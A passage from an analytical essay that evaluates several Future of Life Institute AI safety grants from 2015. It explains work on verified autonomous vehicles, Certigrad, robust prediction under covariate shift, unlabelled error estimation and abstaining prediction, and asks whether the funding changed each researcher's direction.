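Ermon's defenders could reply that the research counted as safety research regardless of who funded it. Verification was first on FLI's list of topics, and a proven limit on an algorithm's error is close to what verification provides. In his slides for FLI, *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2017), Ermon listed accurate reasoning as one of two requirements for safety and said that his approach could handle extreme, unsafe events. He had a point, because a crash that happens in one scenario in a million will probably not appear in a sample of ten thousand, and the parity method does not rely on finding it by chance.

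The other requirement on Ermon's list was a precise model, but his guarantees do not cover that. They limit the difference between the computed probability and the probability according to the model. If the model leaves out black ice on the road, the car can crash even when the computation is perfectly accurate, as FLI's article about his work also points out.

The defence has a second problem. To show that a crash is unlikely, an engineer needs an upper bound on its probability. The methods that gained the most speed, short constraints and their faster alternatives, gave good lower bounds but often poor upper bounds.

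Even if both problems were solved, the defence would show only that Ermon described his research fairly. WISH already had a worst-case guarantee in 2013, so if work on such guarantees counts as safety research, Ermon was doing safety research two years before the grant. FLI's money may have sped up his research, but there is little sign that the money changed its direction.

### Contact with safety researchers and later work

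Ermon had some contact with people who worried about advanced AI. MIRI's website hosts his slides on accuracy guarantees. The slides explain the three results from the grant period in some detail, and their text does not mention safety. Ermon ends with his "dream" of general-purpose inference that is both provably accurate and fast enough for large problems. The slides are evidence that MIRI was interested in his methods, but not that anyone there used them, so they do not settle the use test.

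For the second year of the grant, Ermon planned to move from computing probabilities to making decisions, with provable worst-case guarantees. This work was closer to the self-driving car in his proposal, since a car has to act on its estimates. His 2017 slides list a first paper on decisions under uncertainty, published in 2016, among the project's results.

Later descriptions of his research give a different motive. Stanford HAI's *Stefano Ermon*, an undated university profile, says that he works on probabilistic modelling of data and is motivated by computational sustainability, the use of computing for environmental and social problems. TWIML's *Stefano Ermon*, a podcast's page about him, gives the same motive and includes robust decision-making under uncertainty among his interests. It lists his affiliations as Stanford and the company Inception.

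## Formal proof: the projects of André Platzer and Alex Aiken

Ermon borrowed the idea of a "certificate" from formal verification, and two other grantees worked in that field itself. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University already had software for proving that vehicles obey safety rules, and he wanted to extend this long-running research to vehicles controlled by AI. Alex Aiken of Stanford, a specialist in programming languages, proposed to prove that the code inside an AI system carries out the mathematics its designers intended. His project had few precedents. In its call, FLI summed up verification as "Did I build the system right?", and both projects plainly fitted that description.

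### A car that must stop in time

Platzer studies cyber-physical systems, in which a computer makes decisions and the laws of motion determine what happens next. Cars, aircraft and robots are examples. A program runs in separate steps, but a car's speed and position change continuously between them, so a proof about the program alone cannot show that the car will avoid a collision. Platzer's differential dynamic logic describes the program and the motion together. If α stands for the whole system, the formula

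[α] φ

means that φ is true in every state that α can reach.

*Safe AI for CPS*, by Nathan Fulton and his doctoral advisor, Platzer, gives the example of a car on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. The car is at position p and has speed v, and the obstacle is at position o. At least once every T seconds, the controller either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B. A disturbance, such as a slope or a gust of wind, can add up to d_max to the car's acceleration. The task is to prove that p < o at all times.

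The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. Here the invariant links distance, speed and braking force:

o − p > v² / (2(B − d_max))

The right-hand side is the distance the car needs to stop if the disturbance weakens its brakes as much as possible. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 6 m/s² and a disturbance of up to 1 m/s², that distance is 400/10 = 40 metres. The argument then has four steps:

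1. The car starts with more room than its stopping distance. The theorem assumes this.
2. If the controller brakes, the car uses up some of the room, but its stopping distance shrinks by at least as much, so the invariant still holds.
3. Before accelerating, the controller must check that the invariant would still hold after T seconds of the fastest possible acceleration. If it would not, the controller has to brake.
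4. A stopping distance is never negative, so while the invariant holds the obstacle is still ahead of the car.

The check in step 3 requires more distance than the invariant does. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and decides every half second, it could travel 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 m/s before its next decision. It would then need another 46.2 metres to stop, so it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 56.6 metres away.

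The proof covers every combination of speed, distance and disturbance that meets the assumptions, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer argue that nobody can safely ignore a disturbance with a probability of 5%, because it may still occur during a long drive. A mistake in the formulas can be just as dangerous. Their printed acceleration check omits the obstacle's position, apparently through a misprint, though a later formula includes it. A controller built from the printed version could drive into the obstacle, and anyone who tried to prove it safe would get stuck at step 3.

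The theorem takes the obstacle's position as given, so it doesn't cover cases where a camera fails to see the obstacle. It also doesn't require the car to be useful, since a car that never moves satisfies it.

### KeYmaera X and proof certificates

No algorithm can settle every formula of this kind, so people have to guide the proofs while software fills in routine steps and checks the result. Platzer had built a program called KeYmaera for this purpose before the grant. *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (Kumar, 2016) gives the text of Platzer's proposal, for which FLI recommended $200,000. Platzer wrote that he had used KeYmaera to analyse ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, "albeit with non-negligible effort". The effort was worthwhile for a system of worldwide importance but would put off most other developers. He proposed to reduce the effort so that more people would verify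 systems that use AI.

In the first year, the group worked mainly on KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. It added contextual equivalence reasoning, which lets the prover replace an expression deep inside a large formula with one it has proved equivalent, without taking the formula apart. The group tried the new techniques on parts of its existing ACAS X proof. It also released the source code, and Platzer switched his undergraduate course to KeYmaera X, which let the group improve the software by watching students use it.

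Platzer considered KeYmaera X far more trustworthy than its predecessor, KeYmaera. *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018) reports his estimate that a mistake in any of some 66,000 lines of code could have made KeYmaera accept a false proof. In KeYmaera X, only about 2,000 lines carry that risk. The rest of the program can search for proofs freely because this small core checks every result. FLI's grant paid for what Kumar called "major contributions" to KeYmaera X, so it was probably not the only source of money.

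In a paper presented in January 2016, Fulton and Platzer took another approach to trust. They developed a logic in which a proof is itself a formal object that records how the conclusion follows from the axioms. For the car, this record would include why braking and permitted acceleration preserve the invariant. They aimed to produce a certificate that a separate program could check, so that users would not have to rely on KeYmaera X alone. The paper's title describes it as a step "toward" such certificates.

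According to Kumar, the group expected the certificates to help it turn verified models into working code. It also hoped they would serve as lasting explanations of why an AI-controlled system was safe, provided someone could first describe the system in differential dynamic logic. The connection with AI therefore depended mostly on future work. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report* describes the paper's contribution as a more robust core infrastructure for verifying physical-computational systems, without mentioning AI.

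The conference took place less than five months after the September 2015 start date in FLI's call, so the work was probably under way before the money arrived. As with Ermon, the first year largely continued an existing programme. Faster proofs would help people verify AI-based systems, but they would help just as much with a conventional autopilot. The year's work does poorly on the continuity and problem-choice tests.

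### Proofs about a controller that learns

Platzer's group planned to spend the second year modeling AI-based systems and developing ways to prove them safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) reports work of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn more. Nobody writes the program's rule for choosing actions in advance, so the usual method of proving a controller safe before it runs does not apply directly.

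Their solution, called justified speculative control, surrounds the learner with two checks that KeYmaera X derives from a proof. The first compares what just happened with the model's predictions. If the two agree, the second check limits the learner to actions the proof covers. In the car example, the learner could discover when accelerating saves time, but it could never accelerate with too little room to stop. Fulton and Platzer proved that the system stays safe during and after training, as long as the model's equations of motion are accurate.

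If the car doesn't move as predicted, perhaps because of ice, the proof no longer applies. Stopping the learner from acting at all might make matters worse, so the method allows it any action and rewards it for returning to conditions the model describes. Fulton and Platzer tried this on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The learner tended to return quickly to modeled conditions, but they had no proof that it would stay safe on the way.

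In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer extended the approach to several candidate models. The system discards any model that its observations contradict and obeys the safety limits of all the others. For example, a driver ahead might be looking for a parking space or about to change lanes, and the car can allow for both until its observations rule one out.

In this work, unlike in the first-year papers, the group studied how a proof could constrain behaviour that nobody had programmed, and what a system should do when the assumptions of its proof fail. The group still used its own methods, but the later work does much better on the problem-choice test.

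The evidence that FLI's grant caused the change is circumstantial. The group announced its plan in a progress report to FLI, and Fulton had spoken about grant-supported work at a 2016 workshop called "Safe AI for CPS", a title he and Platzer later used for their review. But reinforcement learning was attracting many researchers in those years, and someone who verified self-driving cars would have had to deal with learning eventually. FLI's money probably helped the group take up learning earlier.

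Platzer's later account of his aims is consistent with this. In December 2018 he told Creighton that the simplicity that makes a system predictable is "somewhat at odds with" the flexibility that AI needs, and that he wanted to balance the two. He hoped for systems that could notice a mistaken assumption and switch to a better model, for example when a car assumed to be speeding up is actually slowing down. Creighton mentioned existential challenges in introducing the interview, but Platzer's quoted statements are about cars and the reliability of his prover.

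### Aiken's plan for certified inference

The Future of Life Institute's *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems* lists Aiken's award as $100,813, about half of Platzer's and very close to the $100,000 at which FLI had told finalists their chances would improve. His project concerned mistakes in code. In his proposal of the same title, Aiken (2015) argued that AI software is likely to "degrade gracefully" when it contains errors. A faulty program may therefore give slightly worse answers instead of crashing, and its developers may never notice.

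An invented example shows the problem. One sensor in a hundred is broken. A broken sensor raises an alarm 90% of the time, and a working one raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After an alarm, the laws of probability give this chance that the sensor is broken:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154

Suppose a programmer mistakenly divides by 0.05, the false alarm rate, instead of the overall alarm rate. The program returns 0.18, which looks plausible. A test that only checks whether the sensor is more likely to be working than broken will not reveal the mistake. An attempt to prove that the program gives the correct probability for all inputs would fail, because the two formulas differ.

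Aiken planned to write such proofs for four standard inference algorithms, and he pointed out that each has its own notion of correctness. The junction tree algorithm computes exact probabilities, so a proof can show that it gives the true answer. Gibbs sampling generates random cases, so a proof has to concern the frequencies they approach in the long run. Mean field and loopy belief propagation produce approximations, and it is less obvious what counts as a correct approximation. Even a flawless implementation of these two would lack the accuracy certificates that Ermon wanted, because the methods themselves are rough.

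Aiken also intended to build a library of the formal mathematics that the proofs required. This was ambitious for a grant of that size.

### What Certigrad proved

Selsam, Liang and Dill, all of Stanford, followed a similar plan for a different part of machine learning with a system called Certigrad, described in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). They started from the same difficulty as Aiken. When training goes badly, the cause may be noisy data, a poor choice of model or a mistake in the code, and developers tend to suspect the code last. They cite a case in Theano, a machine learning library that had been in development for almost ten years. After various experiments, Theano's developers concluded that a training failure was probably caused by a programming error, but they had not found the error when the paper was written.

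To build Certigrad they used Lean, a program in which people write software, state theorems about it and construct proofs that a computer can check. They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + eˣ). A programmer who needs its slope writes 1/(1 + eˣ) and asks Lean to help prove that this is right. Lean reduces the claim to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false unless x = 0. The proof can go no further, and the right-hand side shows what the programmer should have written.

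Certigrad calculates the gradients that guide training. A gradient shows how the cost, a measure of how badly a model performs, responds to a small change in each of the model's internal numbers, θ. Some models include random steps, so a program can only estimate the gradient from samples. The main theorem states that Certigrad's estimates are right on average:

E[estimated gradient] = ∇θ E[cost]

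Here E is the average over the random steps and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to θ. If a coding error made the estimates systematically too large, this equation would be false and the proof would fail. Selsam and colleagues made two errors in a short, simple piece of code that sped up the calculation, and they found both when they attempted the proof.

They then trained a model on images of handwritten digits. It learned as well as the same model did in Google's TensorFlow, a standard machine learning library, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer. But they had to write the mathematical library from scratch, and they acknowledge that the method substantially increased their workload, though they found the work less mentally demanding.

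The theorem is about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. Certigrad also leaves matrix arithmetic to Eigen, a fast software library that Selsam and colleagues did not verify. Users must show that their own model meets the theorem's mathematical preconditions, such as that certain functions have well-defined slopes, and Selsam and colleagues did this for the model they trained. Further work could close most of these gaps.

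Closing them would not ensure that the cost function is a good one. Certigrad accepts whatever cost function the user supplies, and the proof shows only that the gradient matches it, even if it rewards the wrong behaviour, as in Russell and colleagues' example of the robot vacuum cleaner. A correct gradient also does not protect a model against distribution shift. The theorem does rule out incorrect gradients, which are otherwise very hard to detect.

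### Whose grant paid for Certigrad?

Certigrad is the obvious candidate for the result of Aiken's project, but the record is incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's profile of him, *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*, reproduces his proposal but lists no publications or progress, while FLI's profile of Platzer lists both. FLI's 2016 annual report attributes none of the grantees' 43 papers to Aiken.

Selsam and colleagues thank FLI and give a grant number, but they don't say whose grant it was. Aiken is neither an author nor among the people they thank. Percy Liang, the second author, had his own FLI grant, which could have funded the work. Aiken's grant is the likelier source, though this is unconfirmed. Certigrad closely matches his argument and his plan for a mathematical library, while Liang's proposal dealt with changed conditions, not errors in code. However, Certigrad doesn't implement any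 of the four algorithms Aiken named.

The answer matters less for an assessment of the whole round, because FLI paid for Certigrad in either case. The paper credits no other funder. It gives the trouble caused by programming errors as the reason for the work and does not discuss dangerous AI, so someone could read it as ordinary software engineering. But it replaced the usual standard of success, good performance in tests, with a complete proof, the standard Aiken called for in his safety argument. This makes it a better case on the problem-choice test than Ermon's papers or Platzer's first year.

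### Did verification need FLI's money?

The main objection to both grants is that verification had well-established funders, while FLI had wanted projects that DARPA would generally not fund. The best evidence for this objection is Platzer's own list of funded work, *Research Projects of André Platzer*, which includes FLI alongside the NSF, DARPA, the US Office of Naval Research and the US Department of Transportation. He was one of seven investigators on a project in HACMS, the DARPA programme that Russell and colleagues had cited. Another of the seven, Manuela Veloso, also won an FLI grant.

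Two of Platzer's NSF grants were especially similar to his FLI project. One supported methods for reasoning about "knowledge and learning" in cyber-physical systems. *Knowledge-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, a page on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, lists its dates as January 2015 to December 2017, so it began before FLI's grant and overlapped with most of it. The other supported finding invariants like the one in the car example automatically, so that novices could verify systems and experts could do it faster. Platzer had offered FLI much the same benefit of reducing the effort each proof took.

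FLI's defenders could reply that hardly anyone was applying these methods to systems that learn. Selsam and colleagues describe Certigrad as the first use of machine-checked proof in developing a machine learning system. This is their own claim, but if it is even roughly right, Aiken proposed work in 2015 that existing programmes were not producing. Fulton and Platzer wrote in 2018 that traditional verification left open how to obtain guarantees for reinforcement learning.

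The reply works well for Certigrad and for Platzer's later research, but not for his first year, when the group was improving a general-purpose prover. The NSF's interest in knowledge and learning suggests that he might have found money for the later research too. His project as a whole probably fails the funding test. Aiken's is more likely to pass, but the evidence is thin because an unusual topic can still attract a conventional funder.

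### Proof-based safety research since then

Proof has since become a larger part of AI safety research. ARIA, a British government research agency, makes the case for it in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative* (2023). ARIA argues that testing will not be reliable enough for AI systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience, and calls mathematical proof a "critical but underexplored" foundation for verifying them. ARIA's concern with cyber-physical systems is close to Platzer's. Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees* describes a similar aim at Zeroth Research, a British non-profit that wants to make formal verification practical for complex cyber-physical AI systems.

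Tegmark, FLI's president at the time of the grants, has also taken up formal proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he reported AI systems' success rates on verified programming in three programming languages: 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. He expected these rates to rise quickly. If AI systems can write the proofs, the labour that held back both Platzer and Selsam becomes much less of an obstacle.

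These efforts have similar aims to the two FLI projects, but that doesn't show that they used KeYmaera X, justified speculative control or Certigrad. Using Lean is also weak evidence of a connection, because Lean existed before Certigrad and people can adopt it without knowing of Selsam's work. The use test therefore remains unresolved for both projects. Daniel Selsam did have some early contact with safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute lists him among the eight participants in a MIRI workshop on self-reference and formal verification in April 2016, the year before he published Certigrad.

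## Learning that survives changed conditions: the projects of Brian Ziebart and Percy Liang

Platzer's proofs hold only if a car moves as its equations predict. Similarly, the usual guarantees for machine learning fail under distribution shift, when the data a system encounters differ from the data it was trained on. Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Percy Liang of Stanford both won grants to work on this problem. Ziebart had published a method for handling it in 2014, and his group spent the first year of the grant extending that method. Liang's group, which included Jacob Steinhardt, later a professor at Berkeley, took much of its mathematics from earlier work but used it to seek guarantees that ordinary machine learning does not provide.

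### Prediction as a game against the worst case

The Future of Life Institute published the abstract of Ziebart's proposal without his name, but the method and topics are his. The abstract begins with the remark that "I don't know" is a safe answer to many questions. People become less certain when they move from the known to the unknown, whereas AI systems tend to become more certain. Ziebart proposed to start by asking what is the worst that could be true, given everything the system has seen.

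He meant to study covariate shift, a kind of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct labels does not. For example, the camera of a self-driving car trained by day records different images at night, but whether a particular image shows a pedestrian doesn't depend on how common such images are.

The standard remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. Suppose one training photograph in 1,000 shows snow, but half the photographs the model sees in use will. Each snowy training photograph then gets a weight of 500, and each of the others a weight of about 0.5. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, ten snowy ones carry half the weight, so the model depends heavily on which ten the researchers happened to collect.

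In 2014 Liu and Ziebart, in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, described an alternative. They treated prediction as a game:

1. The researchers compute some averages from the training data, such as how often an upright shape goes with the label "pedestrian".
2. The predictor assigns a probability to each label for every possible input.
3. An imaginary opponent chooses the true labels. The opponent may choose any labelling that reproduces the averages from step 1, and picks the one that costs the predictor most on the inputs expected in use.
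4. The researchers keep the predictor that does best against this opponent.

Such a procedure is called minimax, because it minimises the maximum loss. Liu and Ziebart measured loss by the negative logarithm (to base 2) of the probability the predictor gave to the correct label. With two labels, a prediction of 50% gives a loss of 1 whichever label is correct. A prediction of 95% gives a loss of only 0.07 if it is right but 4.3 if it is wrong. Where there are no training examples, the opponent can choose labels freely without changing the averages, so any confident prediction risks a large loss and 50% is the safest answer.

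For two labels, their solution comes to

P(pedestrian | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r·s))

Here s is the score that the trained model gives to image x, and r is how common images like x were in training divided by how common they are in use. If s is 3 and such images are equally common in both, the prediction is 95%. If they were ten times rarer in training than in use, the prediction falls to 57%, and if training included none at all, it is exactly 50%. Logistic regression, a standard method, does not use r, so it would give 95% for that score in all three cases.

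Liu and Ziebart treated estimating r as a separate problem. The estimate matters for safety because the formula also gives extremely confident predictions for inputs that are common in training but rarely expected in use. If the engineers misjudge what the car will encounter, some of the overconfidence can return.

Liu and Ziebart tested the method on four public datasets, including one that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. They drew 50 deliberately unrepresentative training samples from each. On all four datasets, their method's average loss was below 1, the loss from always answering 50%. Logistic regression and reweighting did significantly worse than always answering 50% on three of the datasets. On the fourth, the older methods' assumptions happened to hold, and they made better predictions than Liu and Ziebart's cautious method.

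### Ziebart's group after the award

Liu and Ziebart had ended their paper with plans to try other measures of loss and other kinds of prediction. In *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016), Xiangli Chen and colleagues extended the approach from predicting labels to predicting numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle. They describe their approach as one that "embraces the uncertainty resulting from sample selection bias", the same words Liu and Ziebart had used for their own method. They presented the work at the same conference as the variational paper by Ermon's group. That paper was public by October 2015, so Chen and colleagues had probably done much of their work before the grant began or soon after.

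The Future of Life Institute also lists a 2016 paper by Rizal Fathony and colleagues on adversarial multiclass classification. "Adversarial" refers to the imaginary opponent, and "multiclass" to tasks with more than two labels. Liu and Ziebart had avoided such tasks in their experiments by merging labels into two groups. Fathony and colleagues related the game to risk minimisation, the standard practice of choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data.

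One part of Ziebart's proposal was more specific to safety. He wanted to take into account that some mistakes are worse than others. For example, failing to see a pedestrian is far worse than braking for a shadow. This was not the main subject of either 2016 paper.

The group also studied active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label. The FLI proposal included this topic, and Liu (2016) outlined a programme of research on it in *Robust Classification Under Covariate Shift with Application to Active Learning*. She said she expected covariate shift because labelled data can be missing, hard to obtain or too expensive to collect evenly. These are practical concerns in almost any use of machine learning.

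Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017) later acknowledged, in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, that the method's caution can leave "too much uncertainty" in predictions about the new data. If the researchers compute too few averages in step 1, the opponent has so much freedom that the predictor answers close to 50% almost everywhere it matters, which is safe but not useful. Liu and colleagues addressed this by using kernels, a standard way of working with very large numbers of such averages at once.

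In an undated interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, Ziebart said he wanted systems to notice their uncertainty and ask for more information. He called overconfidence "kind of a fundamental issue in how we design these predictors". By then he was also working on object detection, where a program draws a box around each object in a picture. Ten people asked to draw the boxes would probably produce ten different ones, so he added such disagreement to the training data. According to the interview, this improved performance by more than 16% over the best rival technique. That figure measures ordinary accuracy, not whether the program was cautious when it should have been.

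The project does badly on the continuity test and little better on the problem-choice test. Ziebart was already asking how a predictor should behave far from its training data, so the safety aim did not lead him to a new question. The NSF had supported the 2014 paper through a grant about robots that work alongside people, so a conventional funder had already paid for research on the central method. By the definition used here, at least the first year's work was probably relabeling.

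Even so, Ziebart's description of his research as safety work was fairer than Ermon's. Ermon's guarantees do not help when a model is wrong about the world, whereas Ziebart's method makes a model less confident where it is most likely to be wrong. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had named robustness to changes of context as a promising direction. FLI could reasonably have wanted more of this research, but it probably did not need to persuade Ziebart to do it.

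### Liang's three-part plan

The Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* lists Liang's award as $255,160, slightly more than Ermon's. Liang complained that systems often fail silently under new conditions, because most cannot detect when their assumptions no longer hold and continue to make predictions. He hoped to lay the groundwork for "safe-by-design" AI and planned research in three areas.

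To make models robust to context change, Liang wanted to train them to work under every set of conditions in a "safe" family. Like Ziebart, he planned to use minimax methods, but his opponent would choose the conditions. In Ziebart's game, the researchers know what mix of inputs to expect and the opponent chooses the labels.

Liang's plan for learning from partial supervision was to infer hidden causes that the training data do not label. In the lay summary, he warned of a self-driving car that passes its tests without understanding "the human values underlying the desired outputs", whereas the technical abstract describes the problem as algorithms fitting the data without learning the reason for a prediction. He proposed to address this with statistical methods for hidden variables. Better such methods could help a model learn what people want, but they are far from an understanding of human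 values.

Failure detection meant checking whether a system's assumptions still hold while it runs, and switching to a reasonable fallback if they do not. This part of the plan has the clearest connection to safety, since a car that detects a problem can slow down before it makes a dangerous decision.

### Estimating errors without labels

In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed how to estimate a model's error under new conditions when none of the new data is labelled. This is impossible without further assumptions, because the correct labels could be anything. They assumed that each input splits into three parts, called views, which are independent of one another once the correct label is fixed.

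An invented example shows why three views are enough. Suppose a camera, a radar and a microphone each report whether a pedestrian is present. Each sensor is as accurate when a pedestrian is present as when one is absent, and the sensors' errors are independent. Over many unlabelled scenes, the camera and radar agree 74% of the time, the camera and microphone 66%, and the radar and microphone 62%.

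For each pair, subtract the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement. This gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the camera is right with probability a₁, let c₁ = 2a₁ − 1, and define c₂ and c₃ in the same way for the radar and microphone. Independence implies that

c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32, c₂c₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

c₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

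So c₁ is 0.8 and the camera is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which needs no labeled scenes, gives 80% for the radar and 70% for the microphone.

The equations have another solution, with identical rates of agreement, in which c₁ is −0.8 and all three devices are wrong more often than right. Steinhardt and Liang faced the same ambiguity with any number of labels. They resolved it by reporting the lowest error that any renaming of the labels would produce. That figure is correct only if the model still matches the true labels on the whole. If a change in conditions reversed the meaning of the labels, their estimate of the error would be far too low.

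Statisticians had used agreement to estimate rates of error since 1979. Steinhardt and Liang extended the idea to models that report probabilities, for which simple counts of right and wrong answers aren't sufficient. They worked with averages of products of the three views' scores, much like the products in the example, and solved the resulting equations for the error. To get within ε of the answer with probability 1 − δ, they need a number of unlabelled examples proportional to

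log(2/δ) / ε²

Halving the permitted error takes four times as many examples. The number of examples needed also grows with the number of possible labels and the rarity of the rarest one, but not with the number of parameters in the model. The theorem holds even if the new data doesn't resemble the training data. Unlike methods that assume covariate shift, it also allows the relation between inputs and labels to change.

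They tested the method on handwritten digits that they had altered to fit the assumption. Each image combined pixels from three different pictures of the same digit. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and then dimmed parts of the test images by increasing amounts. They used 10,000 unlabelled test images to estimate the model's error, and the estimates were accurate at every level of dimming.

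They could also use the estimates to retrain the model. Retraining made the model worse when the change in conditions was small, but after a large change the retrained model did much better than the original and nearly as well as one trained on labelled images from the new conditions. Retraining usually worked even when the original model had been trained on only 300 labelled images, though less reliably.

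Real data will rarely split into three independent views. If heavy rain affects the camera, radar and microphone together, they may all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and left open whether the method could tolerate views that are only partly independent.

### Answering only when every rule agrees

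In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) wanted a system that either answers correctly or replies "don't know". Their example is a user who asks how many painkillers to take. Their system translates questions into database queries by learning which words correspond to which parts of a query.

Suppose it has three training examples:

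- "cities in Iowa" becomes *city, Iowa*;
- "cities in Ohio" becomes *city, Ohio*;
- "area of Iowa" becomes *area, Iowa*.

In the examples, *city* could come from either "cities" or "in", and *area* from either "area" or "of", so four rules fit the data. For "area of Ohio", all four give *area, Ohio*, so the system can safely answer. For "area in Ohio", they give four different results, so the system returns "don't know". An ordinary program would pick one rule and answer both questions.

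With a larger vocabulary, there are too many consistent rules to list. Khani and colleagues proved that the system needs to compare only two, provided it picks them at random in a suitable way. If those two agree on a question, with probability 1 all the others do too. To make this fast, they allowed some unrealistic rules, such as ones with fractional word counts. These added rules can make the system answer less often but cannot make it answer wrongly.

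The guarantee holds for any mix of questions, even one an adversary chooses. The adversary can only make the system say "don't know" more often. But it requires the true rule to be among those the system considers, and the training examples to contain at most a limited number of errors.

For a realistic test, they used GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The system produced the complete correct query for 59% of the test questions and never gave a wrong one. The best existing system, published by Liang and two colleagues in 2011, answered 91.1% of the questions correctly, and 91.1% of the answers it gave were correct. Khani and colleagues caution that the figures are not quite comparable, partly because the older systems had more hand-designed features. They suggest using their method to certify the easy cases and leaving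 the rest to people.

Since GeoQuery's questions violate the theorem's assumptions, the perfect score was an experimental result that the theorem did not guarantee. The score is also based on only about 165 answers. Making no mistakes in that many is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%, which would be too high for advice about painkillers.

### What the safety aim changed

Liang's project does considerably better than Ziebart's on the problem-choice test. In 2011 Liang sought the highest accuracy on GeoQuery. In 2016 he and his co-authors left about two questions in five unanswered to avoid errors, which was a good result by their standard, though poor by the usual one. In slides for FLI, Liang (2017) presented error estimation and unanimous prediction as new "specifications", meaning new definitions of what a learning algorithm should deliver. Both also contribute to his plan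 to detect failures, since error estimation measures how often a model is wrong and unanimous prediction stops it from guessing.

Much of this work still built on earlier research. Steinhardt and Liang relied on statistical tools that Liang had been developing since at least 2012, and they used software from one of his 2013 papers. Other researchers had stated the problem of estimating error from unlabelled data in 2010, and work on programs that may decline to answer goes back to 1970. The group added stronger guarantees under weaker assumptions about the data.

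The safety grant may not have been the reason for the change. Steinhardt and Liang say they wanted machine learning systems with "contracts", like the guarantees that ordinary software components provide about their outputs. They took this challenge from a 2015 talk by Léon Bottou at a leading machine learning conference. Khani and colleagues wanted reliable question answering, and credit an NSF grant as well as FLI's. Neither paper discusses AI more capable than people, and a researcher interested only in dependable software could have written either one.

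Steinhardt's other activities make a safety motive more plausible. In June 2016 he organised a workshop on reliable machine learning with Liang, two MIRI researchers and others. In his undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, he writes that AI may surpass "almost all human labor" and that he wants to help prepare for it, "starting from a foundation of basic research". In a talk, *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) set out to connect failures in current systems with those people fear in future ones. The profile and the talk can't prove why he chose a problem in 2016, but they are consistent with a safety motive.

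The safety aim probably influenced what Liang's group counted as success. FLI's money may also have made it easier to spend time on a system that answers fewer questions than its predecessors, but because the NSF supported the work too, it is uncertain how much difference FLI's money made.

### Did safety researchers build on the results?

Ziebart's own group continued to develop his method, but that is not enough to pass the use test. Liang's group went on to study certified defences against adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration below a given size can succeed, so this work continued the search for worst-case guarantees. Its link to the 2015 grant is unconfirmed, and similar people and aims are not enough reason to credit the grant.

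There is better evidence that the problems lasted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists four problems that were ready for research. Two of them, withstanding hazards and identifying hazards, closely resemble the robustness and failure detection in Liang's proposal. Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, so the resemblance may partly reflect his continuing interests. Researchers can also adopt a problem without using earlier solutions to it, and the use test remains unresolved for both error estimation and unanimous prediction.

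## Unknown unknowns: Thomas Dietterich's project

Ziebart and Liang mostly studied systems whose options still include the right answer when conditions change. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University studied cases where none of the options is right, such as when a program that recognises insects receives a photograph of a leaf. When FLI opened its competition, Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers. He wrote and spoke about the risks of AI before, during and after the grant, so readers can compare his research with what he told his colleagues to do.

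FLI recommended $200,000 for Thomas Dietterich's project, *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, the same amount as for Platzer's. In his summary, Dietterich described three stages of AI research. Early programs played chess or proved theorems in small worlds that their designers knew completely. Since the 1980s, researchers have used probability to handle "known unknowns", such as which of several listed diseases a patient has. The third stage concerns "unknown unknowns", things the model leaves out, such as a disease that nobody had described when the programmers wrote the list.

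Dietterich proposed systems that would detect such surprises, act cautiously and ask people for help. AI planners normally choose the action with the best expected result. His would first make sure their actions avoided unsafe outcomes, and only then look for the best result. He also wanted the systems to monitor as many variables as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant to the task. For example, a delivery robot that tracks only its route cannot detect that it has knocked over a road sign.

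### Why a leaf becomes an insect

Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates the problem with one of his own projects. Scientists monitor the health of streams by counting the insects in them, which takes a lot of expert time. His team trained a vision system to sort photographs into 54 categories of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and it did well in tests. But real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The program had learned to divide all possible images among the 54 categories, so it would always label a leaf as some kind of insect.

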